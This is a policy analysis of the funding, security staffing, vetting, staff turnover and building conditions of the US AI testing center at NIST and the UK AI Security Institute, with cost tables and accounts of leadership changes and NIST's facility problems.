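IFP has published the most detailed public estimate of what the US center needs, with budgets for two versions. A "limited" center, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and draft basic standards but have little capacity to work with companies or foreign partners. An "equipped" center, at $84 million, could do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The president's request for 2027 is close to the cost of the limited version. NIST prepared the request before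 the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose skill at cyberattacks prompted IFP to argue for more funding.

The model starts with the cost of one full-time employee. IFP uses a salary of $195,200, which in 2025 was the top of the highest grade on the general federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices, equipment and other internal costs. The multiplier is based on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. The result is about $350,000, the same rate as in the security calculation above. IFP applies this rate to all staff, and acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

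NIST's figures suggest that the rate is reasonable, or perhaps low. In 2026 its laboratory programs had $843.9 million for 2,281 full-time equivalents, or about $370,000 each. Its cybersecurity and privacy program had $473,000 per full-time equivalent, and its AI program had $683,000. These figures include grants, outside contracts and other costs that would not rise with every new employee, so they are better read as upper limits on what a new employee would cost.

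IFP then estimates the staff needed for four kinds of work. Bringing AI experts into government would cost $3.5 million, and developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million. Running the evaluations and monitoring progress in AI would cost $13.7 million, and sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million. The total is $52 million, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each.

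For the remaining costs, IFP adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, 10% for overhead, and then 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. The table applies these published rates and assumes that the $52 million covers only staff.

| Step in the equipped version | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of work | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Support staff | 5.2 | 8.7 |
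| Overhead, 10% | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Outside contracts, 10% | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Computing, 8% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 74.2 | 78.8 |

The result is $5 million to $10 million less than IFP's estimate. IFP describes that estimate as "up to $84M," so it may have allowed more for leadership and support staff. The difference does not affect IFP's main conclusion, since even the lower total is more than seven times the center's appropriation and close to what UK AISI receives.

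The breakdown in IFP's paper has no separate line for the center's own security. The security work it describes is usually a service to others. The center would develop standards for secure data centers and incident response, and the equipped version would help companies protect their AI technology from theft. The model implicitly includes some money for protecting the center itself, because the 1.8 multiplier is based on NIST's internal costs, which should cover ordinary computer security and guards. But those costs reflect what NIST as a whole spends to protect a measurement laboratory, and a center that foreign intelligence services have reason to target needs more.

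Security staff could also fill support posts. At IFP's ratios, an equipped center would have between 15 and 25 of these posts, which would also have to cover its leaders, operations staff and the people who prepare briefings. The full security operation would need 18.3 of them, leaving few or none for anything else. A realistic budget would therefore have to add most of the $6.4 million, bringing the equipped version to about $90 million. The limited version would rise from $26 million to about $32 million, a much larger proportional increase.

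### Security as a share of each budget

The table shows the estimated costs of round-the-clock monitoring and of the full security operation as shares of the budgets that the institutes have, might get or are thought to need.

| Annual budget | Monitoring only, $3.6 million | Full operation, $6.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| US center, 2026 appropriation: $10 million | 36% | 64% |
| US center with half of the loan: $15 million | 24% | 43% |
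| US center, authorization in H.R. 9363: $20 million | 18% | 32% |
| US center, 2027 request: $28 million | 13% | 23% |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30: £60 million (about $80 million) | 5% | 8% |
| Equipped US center, as IFP estimates: $84 million | 4% | 8% |

With $10 million, the US center cannot run its own serious security operation and still be a testing institute, because monitoring alone would take more than a third of its money. With $28 million, the full operation would still strain the budget, but it would leave $21.6 million for testing, more than twice the whole current appropriation. The 2027 request therefore matters more for security than its stated purposes suggest, provided the center's leaders are willing to use some of the new positions for security work, which produces no evaluations.

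UK AISI, by contrast, can afford security on this scale. The full operation would cost it about £4.8 million a year, less than the £6 million by which its budget fell after 2025/26. A team of that size would still take a noticeable part of a budget that buys less each year. The British share is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation uses American salaries.

These percentages don't show what either institute spends on security. NIST's budget tables include the center in a single line for AI, and DSIT's plan gives UK AISI one line with no breakdown. UK AISI has advertised for security engineers, so part of its budget goes to security, but an outsider cannot tell whether that part is 2% or 10%.

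The shares could also be too high because a parent body already pays for some of the protection. If NIST's central staff watch the center's network at night, the center does not have to pay for the same analysts, and might need to add only a few specialists who understand AI testing. On the other hand, the estimates leave out building repairs, one-time purchases, and the hours researchers lose when files are harder to reach.

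A cheaper design would do more to make security affordable for the US center than any of the budget increases now before Congress. If the center could protect a small enclave at the Defense Department's price for a small contractor, the annual cost would be $490,000, only 5% of its appropriation. Setup would cost $2.7 million, or 27% of one year's budget, but the Commerce Department's fund could cover that kind of one-time expense. The center would still depend on NIST for ordinary protections and would need to find people able to run the enclave.

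## Hiring, vetting and keeping staff

An institute with money for a security team still has to find the people, get them through government background checks and persuade them to stay. UK AISI's highest salary for a security engineer is about the same as the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, and frontier labs pay considerably more than either. Keeping people has been the bigger problem in the United States. The US center had three leaders between April and July 2026 and still had no permanent leader in November.

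### What security engineers earn

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute offered security engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, or about $87,000 to $193,000. Each salary combines a civil service base with a technical allowance that brings the total closer to private-sector pay. At the top level the allowance makes up almost half the salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, into the employee's pension. The last column of the table uses that rate.

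| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

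Total pay for these jobs has not risen since the AI Security Institute began building the team. Since its earlier advertisement, the institute has raised base salaries by £4,130 to £5,835 and cut allowances by the same amounts. The change gives a new engineer only about £1,200 to £1,700 a year more in pension contributions.

The top salary on the standard US federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the top British salary. Agencies can pay more for a few posts. With approval from the government's personnel office, for example, "critical position pay" can reach roughly $250,000, about what a cabinet secretary earns. Someone senior has to make the case for each exception, which is harder at a center without a permanent director.

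Frontier labs need no such permission, and in 2025 they commonly advertised base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $400,000, before shares, for experienced security engineers in San Francisco. That is 1.5 to 2 times the top salary at UK AISI. The US center competes for some of the same people because it has an office in downtown San Francisco as well as one in Washington (Smith 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

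If UK AISI can fill its posts at these salaries, security costs it much less than the earlier estimate of £4.8 million a year, which used American rates. A team of 18.3 full-time equivalents, all paid at the middle of level 5, would cost about £2.3 million in pay and pensions. The remaining £2.5 million of the earlier estimate should cover payroll taxes, tools and office space.

Besides pay, the institute competes for staff by offering access to unreleased models, contact with the prime minister's office, and five days a year for learning. Staff can also work partly from home, occasionally from abroad, or from government offices in six other British cities, which gives the institute's security engineers more to protect.

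### Who UK AISI wants for its security team

In the earlier advertisement, the institute wrote that it was "founding the Security Engineering team" and wanted a technical lead with deep experience of Amazon's cloud. By July 2026 it was looking for a strong software engineer "drawn to security", not necessarily a career security specialist. Experience in detecting intrusions or managing keys was now desirable but not required. The new engineer would spend at least the first year on the institute's cloud systems and software, and would learn the rest from colleagues.

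One possible explanation is that the institute could not get enough specialists. Its salaries are well below those of the labs, and it was still adding to the team many months after founding it. Even the first advertisement, for a "principal" engineer, was open to candidates at all five pay levels, including £65,000, which suggests the institute was not confident of attracting experienced leaders.

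The two advertisements give more evidence that the institute chose engineering skill deliberately. One was for a job leading the team and the other for a job working in it, so the second does not show that the institute lowered its standards for the first. The institute offered the same pay for both. In both, it described the team's approach as building tools that let researchers work quickly and safely, with less emphasis on forbidding things. A good programmer who thinks like an attacker suits that work better than someone who has mainly written policies or watched alerts. The approach also fits David S's argument that well-designed cloud systems need fewer security analysts.

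But an engineer learning security on the job has probably never handled a serious break-in. Safe default settings stop many attacks, but recognizing a skilled intruder takes experience, which mentors can pass on only if someone on the team already has it. Neither advertisement mentions night shifts or being on call, so the institute may rely on another part of government for monitoring. In November 2026 its careers page advertised for a workplace technology engineer but no security engineers. It may have filled its posts or stopped expanding the team.

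### Vetting levels and residence rules

British vetting has several levels, and checkers look further into a candidate's life at each one. The higher levels require longer residence in Britain because checkers need records, which are harder to get for years spent abroad. The table gives the usual periods, taken from the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

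| Level | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, criminal record | None given |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Also police and security service records | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Also credit history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Also detailed finances, referees and a long interview | 10 years or more |

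The July security post required SC clearance and normally five years' residence, which is longer than the careers page lists for that clearance. The institute may have relaxed its rule by November, or it may apply a stricter one to security staff. It seems to have raised the clearance it requires for the security team since founding it. The earlier advertisement required only the baseline standard, with a "strong preference" for people eligible for the Counter Terrorist Check, although the job included designing the protection of model weights.

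UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, and it sponsors visas. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can therefore start in a role that needs no clearance, but usually has to wait at least two years for SC clearance and ten for DV. Someone on a two-year secondment might leave just as they become eligible for SC. The institute also has to separate its files carefully, because staff with and without clearance work together.

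These rules restrict the security team more than the research teams. Researchers can come from anywhere if their roles don't require vetting, but security engineers normally need to have lived in Britain for several years. That excludes most people who have worked on security at a frontier lab, since the largest labs are in California.

US federal agencies normally hire only citizens. Much of the center's work needs no clearance because its evaluations are unclassified, but staff need a clearance to test a model on a classified network. A center with few cleared staff would have to either send the same people to every such test or borrow testers from another agency.

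Vetting also reveals more about some candidates than others. UK AISI checks applicants against a Cabinet Office database of civil servants who were dismissed for fraud, or would have been had they not resigned. They cannot rejoin the civil service for five years. The database contains nothing about someone who has spent their career at AI companies. Ordinary checks also don't reveal whether a candidate plans to return to a lab in two years, which is legal but may matter more to the other labs than an old debt.

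### Short contracts and long checks

UK AISI employs people directly and uses secondments and consulting contracts. Smith reported that the US center brings in experts through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. In 2025 the British and American governments agreed to exchange staff between the two institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

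A seconded employee or guest researcher usually has another employer, and often a second laptop and email account. The institute depends on that employer to report changes to the person's contract, and has to keep files from being moved between its own systems and the other employer's.

Vetting delays are a bigger burden when staff stay only a short time. A four-month check takes up a third of a one-year secondment, compared with one-fifteenth of a five-year stay. UK AISI does not publish how long its recruits wait, but in both governments lower-level checks have generally taken weeks or a few months, and the highest clearances have often taken more than half a year.

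If an institute has 100 staff who stay for an average of five years, about 20 leave each year. If every replacement waits four months for clearance, about seven people are waiting at any time (20 × 4/12). With an average stay of two years, 50 leave each year and about 17 are waiting. About one post in six would then have nobody cleared to handle restricted material. Managers could leave that work undone, give it to overworked colleagues, or quietly let uncleared newcomers help.

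People who come from other parts of government often already hold a clearance that the institute can accept. A secondee from an intelligence agency may be ready to work within days, while an equally trustworthy engineer from a lab has to go through the whole vetting process.

UK AISI does not publish enough information to show which of these cases is closer to the truth there. It gives no turnover rate, typical contract length or breakdown of staff by contract type, only a total of more than 100 technical staff. An average length of service would also be hard to interpret, because the institute is only three years old and has grown quickly, so most of its staff cannot have been there long.

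### Departures and dismissals at the US center

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after a year in the post. She had overseen the institute's first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and she later joined Anthropic.

Two weeks after she left, news organizations reported that the Trump administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Fortune, 2025). It was targeting probationary staff across the government, who are typically in their first year or two in a job and include some recently promoted employees (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*). Such cuts are especially dangerous for a new organization. The institute was 15 months old, so nearly everyone there could have been on probation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025)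 concluded that the cuts would gut it.

The dismissals turned out to be much smaller. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices for the government's semiconductor program, according to Axios (2025). None were technical staff. The institute survived, but its employees had spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs, and some could easily have found better-paid ones.

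NIST lost more people through offers of paid resignation and early retirement. Its Computer Security Division shrank by more than 20%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The division has no duty to guard the center, but a small center without its own security team would naturally turn to it for advice.

The center's leadership became unstable in April 2026. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as director on a Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, telling the Daily Signal that it had "decided to move in a different direction". *Trump Admin Changes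 Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that this happened while Burns was still in the process of joining.

By either account, the center had to start bringing in a new director and then reverse the process within days. The dismissal probably also made recruiting harder. Experience at a frontier lab is one of the best qualifications for testing frontier models, and other candidates now knew that having it could get them dismissed if their former employer fell out with the White House.

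Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and later served as a vice president at MITRE, replaced Burns, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for only three weeks, took over as acting head.

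Raman was still doing both jobs on November 8, ABC News reported. By then other staff had also left the center, and its remaining leaders had a second set of superiors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change.

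If each employee costs $350,000, the center's $10 million appropriation pays for at most 28 people. Three senior officials would be more than a tenth of that staff, and probably a much larger share of the people who remember what the labs were promised and why. According to the ABC News article, some people argue that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. More money would also help with security. For now, it is less clear who would decide in an emergency to shut down the center's systems, or to tell a lab that its unreleased model was exposed.

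### Leadership changes at UK AISI

UK AISI has had three directors in three years, but it has usually had a successor ready. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025. His government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists the institute among his responsibilities there, so the person who knew its early decisions best was still available. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ as interim director and returned there in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes his successor, Henry de Zoete, as a longtime government adviser who helped to establish the institute.

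Others have left or taken on additional jobs. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024. According to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and a former OpenAI employee, has split her time between the institute and Downing Street since becoming the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

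In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit research organization. He had come from Google DeepMind and spent two years at the institute, which he called his favorite job to date. He would continue to advise the institute, which lets it keep some of his knowledge but means it must decide what an outside adviser may still see.

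The reorganization of July 2026, which moved the institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, may have disrupted security more than any of these departures. The first security engineer's duties had included aligning the institute's controls with DSIT's. Applications for the next security post closed on July 19, three days before the UK government announced the reorganization. Whoever got the job had to work out which of DSIT's protections the institute could still use and who was now responsible for them.

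### How departures weaken security

Suppose a tester leaves an institute. The personnel office tells the IT staff, who close the tester's account, which ends access to email and most files. But the tester also created API keys that let evaluation programs connect to the labs' models, and these keys still work after the account closes. Some may remain in old code or on a personal laptop, and the lab that issued them may not cancel them unless someone at the institute knows they exist and asks.

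The tester also leaves systems and files behind, perhaps a server that runs old experiments and a folder of weapons questions. The monitoring team may have set its software to ignore that server because its normal traffic looked like hacking. If nobody wrote this down, the tester's successor doesn't know what the server does and hesitates to turn it off. The server then misses security updates, and an intruder who finds it can use it without being monitored.

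Small security teams can also lose a whole safeguard when one person leaves. Two-person control, for example, requires two qualified people. If we assume that each has a 25% chance of leaving in a year and that departures are independent, the chance that at least one will leave is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Training a third person reduces the chance of falling below two to 16%, and a fourth reduces it to 5%. In practice, colleagues often leave together, especially when they all expect to be fired or the same company is hiring, so the true risks are probably higher.

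Staff turnover also weakens monitoring. If analysts leave at the same rate and each replacement takes six months to recruit and vet, an average of 12.5% of posts are empty. A team sized to keep two analysts on duty at all hours would then have only one on duty for a quarter of the year, unless the others worked overtime. Overtime tires analysts, which makes them more likely to miss alerts and to look for another job.

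A tester who leaves to join a lab may have nothing for the institute to recover, but still remembers which attacks defeated the other labs' safeguards, roughly how good their next models were, and what kinds of questions the institute asks. Rules on jobs after government service mostly deal with lobbying and conflicts of interest, and cannot remove that knowledge. The institute can write new questions and let each tester see the results of only one or two labs, but with few testers it would struggle to staff every evaluation that way. A lab that expects testers to join a competitor may also share less with the institute.

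The available evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* covers 27 former federal chief AI officers and finds that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Chief AI officers manage how agencies use AI, and few would have held secrets about unreleased models. But if the same pattern applies to testers, people hired from labs will tend to return to them.

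Leadership changes harm security more slowly. Many security measures annoy researchers or delay tests, so a head of security needs a director who will insist on them anyway. An acting director with a whole agency to run has little time for disputes over them and good reason to leave expensive decisions to a successor. At the US center, those decisions could include whether to assign some of the 34 positions in the 2027 budget request to security.

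There appears to be no public evidence that staff turnover has caused a security incident at either institute. Turnover still gives some reason for concern, because researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that employees who steal company secrets often do so in the weeks around their resignation. This finding helps an institute decide when to watch most closely, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any one leaver is to steal, because the researchers started from known thefts and the great majority of people who change jobs take nothing.

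### What hires from industry bring

An institute that hired only career civil servants would have less turnover but be much worse at its job. Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and few people in the civil service knew as much about how labs build and test their models. Lab experience is also valuable in security, because an engineer who has protected a lab's systems knows which attacks to expect and which controls researchers will tolerate.

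Some staff turnover is useful. A former institute tester who now works at a lab understands what the government needs and may help it get better access. Newcomers also tend to question arrangements that others no longer notice, including insecure ones. Irving wrote that government friction at UK AISI had fallen over time because officials gave the institute more freedom in response to its good results. That freedom helps it recruit people who would never have joined an ordinary department.

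These benefits are greatest in research, where an expert can contribute a lot in two years. In security, much of a person's value comes from knowing the institute's own systems, so one engineer who stays for five years is worth more than a series of equally talented people who each stay for one. UK AISI could afford to pay for longer stays. Moving a full team of 18.3 from the middle of level 5 to the top salary of £145,000 would add about £0.7 million a year, or 1.2% of its budget. The US center could not do the same even with more money from Congress, because the federal pay scale stops at about that salary and each exception needs separate approval.

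## NIST's buildings and physical security

Almost two-thirds of NIST's laboratories fall short of the Commerce Department's standard for building condition, and undercover government agents got into NIST's two main campuses on all 15 attempts. However, the US center's offices are elsewhere, and it appears to do most of its testing on computers outside NIST. These weaknesses are therefore a smaller threat to AI secrets than they first seem, but they would matter much more if the center had to keep models or classified files on NIST's premises.

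### The condition of the campuses

NIST has about 4.6 million square feet of buildings in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, roughly two-thirds as much floor space as the Pentagon. Many date from the 1950s and 1960s. Congress told NIST to commission an outside study of them. The National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science, published it in February 2023 as *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs*.

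The study committee toured both campuses and questioned staff. To judge condition, it used NIST's own index, which compares the repairs a building needs with the cost of replacing it:

condition = 1 − (repair needs ÷ replacement value)

A building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million in repairs scores 85%. The Commerce Department expects buildings critical to an agency's mission, which at NIST means the laboratories, to score at least 90%, and most others to score at least 80%. The committee found that 63% of NIST's research facilities and 69% of its other facilities fell short of these standards.

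Most of these buildings apparently fall well below the standard. A White House assessment in May 2024 rated more than 60% of NIST's floor area as poor or critical (Taylor, 2024, *White House Report Paints Dire Picture of U.S. Research Infrastructure*). The index may overstate the condition of some laboratories because it mainly measures disrepair, and a room in good repair can still be too hot or too dusty for its instruments.

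The committee collected many examples of damage. In Boulder, water from a leaking roof poured onto an electron microscope. Repairs took six months, and then hidden corrosion started a fire that destroyed the instrument, at a replacement cost of $2.5 million. In Gaithersburg, a 1960s water main broke and more than a meter of water built up behind the wall of a laboratory that had helped redefine the kilogram. The pressure buckled the room's steel shielding. Staff told the committee that they lost 10% to 40% of their working time to problems like these.

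Some of the damage was to offices, which is closer to the center's situation. The headquarters building in Gaithersburg flooded six times between 2021 and the committee's visit in March 2022. One leak on the 11th floor reached all but three of the floors below it, and leaks from another floor flood the personnel department once or twice a year. By February 2023 the building, meant for about 500 people, was "basically shut down", NIST's director told the agency's outside advisers (Thomas, 2023, *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*). The director had been working in borrowed spaces since November. Such moves are a security risk because people carry papers and computers to rooms that may not have the same locks.

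A later panel reached similar conclusions about the physics laboratories in Boulder. *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST’s Physics Labs, Panel Finds* (Taylor, 2024) reports that one laboratory had installed an automatic alert so that staff could rush in at any hour to reset their equipment after a power failure. The panel also found that the buildings put off job candidates, especially the most sought-after ones.

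### The repair backlog and the money to reduce it

Deferred maintenance is repair work that an agency has put off. NIST's backlog was $834 million in early 2023, committee member Kent Rochford said in Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. That sum would only return the buildings to their original condition, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023), and modern laboratories would cost more. Three years earlier the backlog was $774.4 million, according to Vaughn's *NIST facilities master plan and update ongoing projects* (2020). It therefore grew by about $20 million a year while NIST was making repairs, although some of the growth may come from inspections that were still under way in 2020.

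In March 2026, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness* (Vanek 2026) put the "mission-critical" backlog at $678 million and described it as the first wave of essential projects. This latest published figure is lower than the older totals, but probably not because of progress, since it evidently leaves out less urgent repairs that they included. Vanek put the cost of modernization as a whole in the billions.

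The National Academies committee endorsed a draft NIST plan to spend $300 million to $400 million a year on construction and major renovation for at least 12 years. It called for another $120 million to $150 million a year for maintenance. In 2026, NIST received $128.0 million for maintenance, which is within the recommended range, but nothing for construction or major renovation. Congress last funded such work in 2018. The president's 2027 request and the House bill would both cut maintenance to $87.8 million.

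Much of this money pays for routine upkeep. The table shows how much is left for the backlog and how long clearing it would take if nothing else decayed and prices stayed the same. The table gives a range for 2026 because Vanek put that year's recurring costs at $53 million and Gates and Szakal put them at about $57 million.

| | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance account | $128.0 million | $87.8 million |
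| Recurring annual costs | $53–57 million | $53.8 million |
| Left for repairs | $71–75 million | $34.0 million |
| Years to clear the 2023 backlog of $834 million | 11–12 | 25 |
| Years to clear the 2026 list of $678 million | 9–10 | 20 |

Twenty-five years is an optimistic estimate for clearing NIST's maintenance backlog. Thomas reported that NIST had about $80 million for maintenance in 2022, when the backlog was growing. The president now requests a similar amount, $87.8 million, and at that level of annual funding NIST might never clear the backlog.

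NIST's spending plans contain little that would keep an intruder out. In 2026 NIST is spending $27 million on the plants that heat and cool its campuses and $48 million on other high-risk repairs. For 2027, Gates and Szakal list $8.6 million for automatic controls in one measurement laboratory and $7.7 million for heating and air conditioning. Emergency repairs and elevators would get $5.5 million each, roofs and outer walls $4.0 million, and life safety $2.6 million. These are sensible priorities for an agency whose steam pipes can explode, as one did in Gaithersburg in 2020 when nobody was nearby.

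NIST's longer list of building projects includes a visitor center and better security at two of the Gaithersburg gates, but NIST gave that project no priority rank. Another project, a parking garage with a data center, ranked eighth of the ten that NIST did rank.

NIST pays for its computer network partly from the same construction account as its buildings. The facilities office has become responsible for the agency's information technology infrastructure, which, according to a National Academies committee, has "its own significant level of deferred maintenance". The committee wanted NIST to stop charging network costs to the construction account, but the network would then need another source of funds. Old network equipment endangers a testing center more directly than a damp laboratory does, because manufacturers eventually stop fixing the equipment's security flaws. The committee did not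 report how old NIST's equipment was.

### Power failures

The Boulder laboratories have power cuts or glitches about 12 times a year. NIST counted 20 outages or surges between August 2019 and April 2020, and estimated the losses at $9 million and 47,000 hours of researchers' time. The facilities office has emergency generators for the central heating and cooling plants but provides none for laboratories. Research teams buy batteries and small generators out of their own budgets.

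The original electrical switches in Gaithersburg's older laboratory buildings are so unsafe that electricians have to cut power to a whole building before they can work on it. Planned maintenance takes operations off-line for a month each year, during which NIST has to stop testing fingerprint and face recognition technology, including the face recognition software that companies submit for evaluation.

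Of the committee's examples, these tests are the most similar to the US center's work, because in both, government staff measure the performance of companies' AI systems. If the center relied on computers in the same buildings, it could lose a month of testing a year. A month could be all the time the center has between getting access to an unreleased model and the model's public launch.

The most conspicuous failure came in December 2025, when a windstorm cut power to the Boulder laboratory that keeps the country's official time. A backup generator took over but failed after two days. In the first alert to users, *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power*, Sherman wrote on December 19 that NIST could not estimate a repair time until staff regained access to the site. Facilities workers already there started a reserve diesel generator. Power was off for about two hours, but large batteries kept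 the clocks and most of the measuring equipment running (Sherman, 2025, *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale*).

WRVO (2025) reported that official time ended up 4.8 microseconds slow. The clocks are normally about five thousand times more accurate than that. Almost nobody who gets the time over the internet could have noticed the difference, because network delays already cause errors of around a millisecond. NIST's time servers in Gaithersburg and Fort Collins kept working throughout.

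Sherman had planned to switch off the Boulder time servers but left them on after staff regained enough monitoring to see that the clocks were stable. The outage was not a security incident, but security analysts who lost their logs in a power cut would also have to decide whether to shut down systems they could no longer watch. The outage also shows the value of a second site, which a small institute can get cheaply by renting computers in more than one of a cloud company's locations.

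Boulder is also at risk of wildfire. Vanek's plan for dangerous days ranges from optional telework to closing the site, either of which would leave fewer people around to notice a stranger. NIST also intends to improve backup power and emergency communications there.

### The undercover tests of 2017

In July 2015, a federal police officer making methamphetamine in a NIST laboratory in Maryland set off an explosion, and the following April officers caught a trespasser in a NIST building in Boulder, Federal News Network reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then reviewed security at both campuses and sent undercover agents to try to get in.

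GAO's *Physical Security* (2017) disclosed only that the agents had gained unauthorized access to various areas of both campuses. At a House hearing on the findings, Representative Lamar Smith said that the agents had succeeded in all 15 attempts, according to Federal Times' *NIST fails physical security test* (2017). Physics World's *Concerns raised over NIST security breaches* said that they used "very basic espionage techniques". Nextgov's *NIST’s Physical Security Falls Short, Undercover Audit Finds* (2017) reported that some of the areas they reached held computers they could have infected.

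GAO called the tests illustrative because the agents chose where and how to try, but 15 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If guards and staff had a one-in-five chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the agents would have had a 3.5% chance of getting in all 15 times (0.8¹⁵).

One cause GAO identified was that staff varied in how well they understood their security duties, although 75% believed NIST's leaders considered security very important. Responsibility was also split between the Commerce Department, which oversaw the guards, and NIST, which managed the locks and badge systems. Neither had a sound method for assessing risk. GAO did not list the buildings' age as a cause. The number of outsiders on the campuses probably also made the guards' work harder. In 2017, NIST hosted about 4,000 guest researchers, facility users and other associates, more than its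 3,500 federal employees.

GAO made four recommendations and later closed all of them as implemented. In 2018 NIST adopted a communication strategy and set deadlines for its security improvements. In 2019 NIST and the Commerce Department revised their rules for assessing risk. GAO had also asked the department to evaluate putting all physical security under one office. The department and NIST finished that evaluation in January 2020 and decided to keep physical security divided between them because they now communicated better.

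The department also retrained its guards and tested them with and without warning, according to an account NIST published. GAO's notes on closing the recommendations describe policies, plans and better cooperation but mention no second round of undercover tests, so it is hard to tell whether the agents would still succeed today. The original tests are nine years old, and NIST's security could have improved a great deal or worsened since then.

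### Where the institutes keep their staff and computers

The US center, CAISI, does not work in NIST's decaying buildings, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they endanger AI secrets. It has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to its careers page, and expects most staff to work there in person. Laboratory buildings make up about 80% of the space on NIST's campuses, and most of the problems that the National Academies committee described affect instruments that need steady temperatures or dry, dust-free air. AI testers don't need these conditions, except for cooling for any computers they keep on site.

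The center's computers also seem to be mostly elsewhere. CAISI (2026) ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on advanced AI chips in the cloud to evaluate it. Closed models normally stay on the AI companies' own computers. In both cases another company guards the machines and supplies their power and cooling, so a flood in Gaithersburg would not stop the tests.

UK AISI works in much the same way. It builds its systems on Amazon's cloud, and one of its job advertisements lists its main office in Whitehall, the government district in central London. Another describes a modern office with cafes, a food court and a gym, which suggests a large building shared with other government bodies. Sharing helps a small institute because somebody else pays for much of the guarding and maintenance. But many people from outside the institute can then enter the building legitimately, so the institute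 has to control entry to its own floors and rooms.

Less is known about the US center's offices, and its careers page does not give their addresses. An office away from the NIST campuses is not necessarily in better condition. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a review of federal property that described ceilings collapsing in courtrooms during trials and judges trapped in elevators for hours. Neither government appears to have published an undercover test of its institute's offices, so the comfort of the London building is weak evidence that it is more secure.

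### How buildings could still weaken AI security

With cloud computing, the most valuable machines are no longer in the office, but the people who can log in to them still are. An intruder at a tester's desk could photograph weapons questions on a screen, steal an unlocked laptop, or plug in a small device that lets an accomplice connect to the network from outside. Encrypted disks, screens that lock quickly, and physical security keys, which staff must have with them to log in, limit the damage. These all cost little compared with repairing a building.

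The 2017 tests are more relevant to this danger than the repair backlog. An employee who asked to see their badges might have stopped GAO's agents, but repairs such as a new roof would not have. Strangers are easier to notice at a center with a few dozen people, because everyone can know everyone else, but this is less true if guest researchers and visitors from the labs come and go often.

The center's ties to NIST still expose it to some of the agency's problems. If its staff use NIST's network and accounts, they depend on equipment that the facilities office maintains. The staff who run those systems work in the same buildings as other NIST employees, and the National Academies committee published a photograph of rainwater collectors under a leak in the Boulder information technology office. NIST also charges its research programs an internal tax to help pay for running its facilities.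 The center's appropriation is part of the research budget, so some of its $10 million presumably goes toward buildings that its staff do not use.

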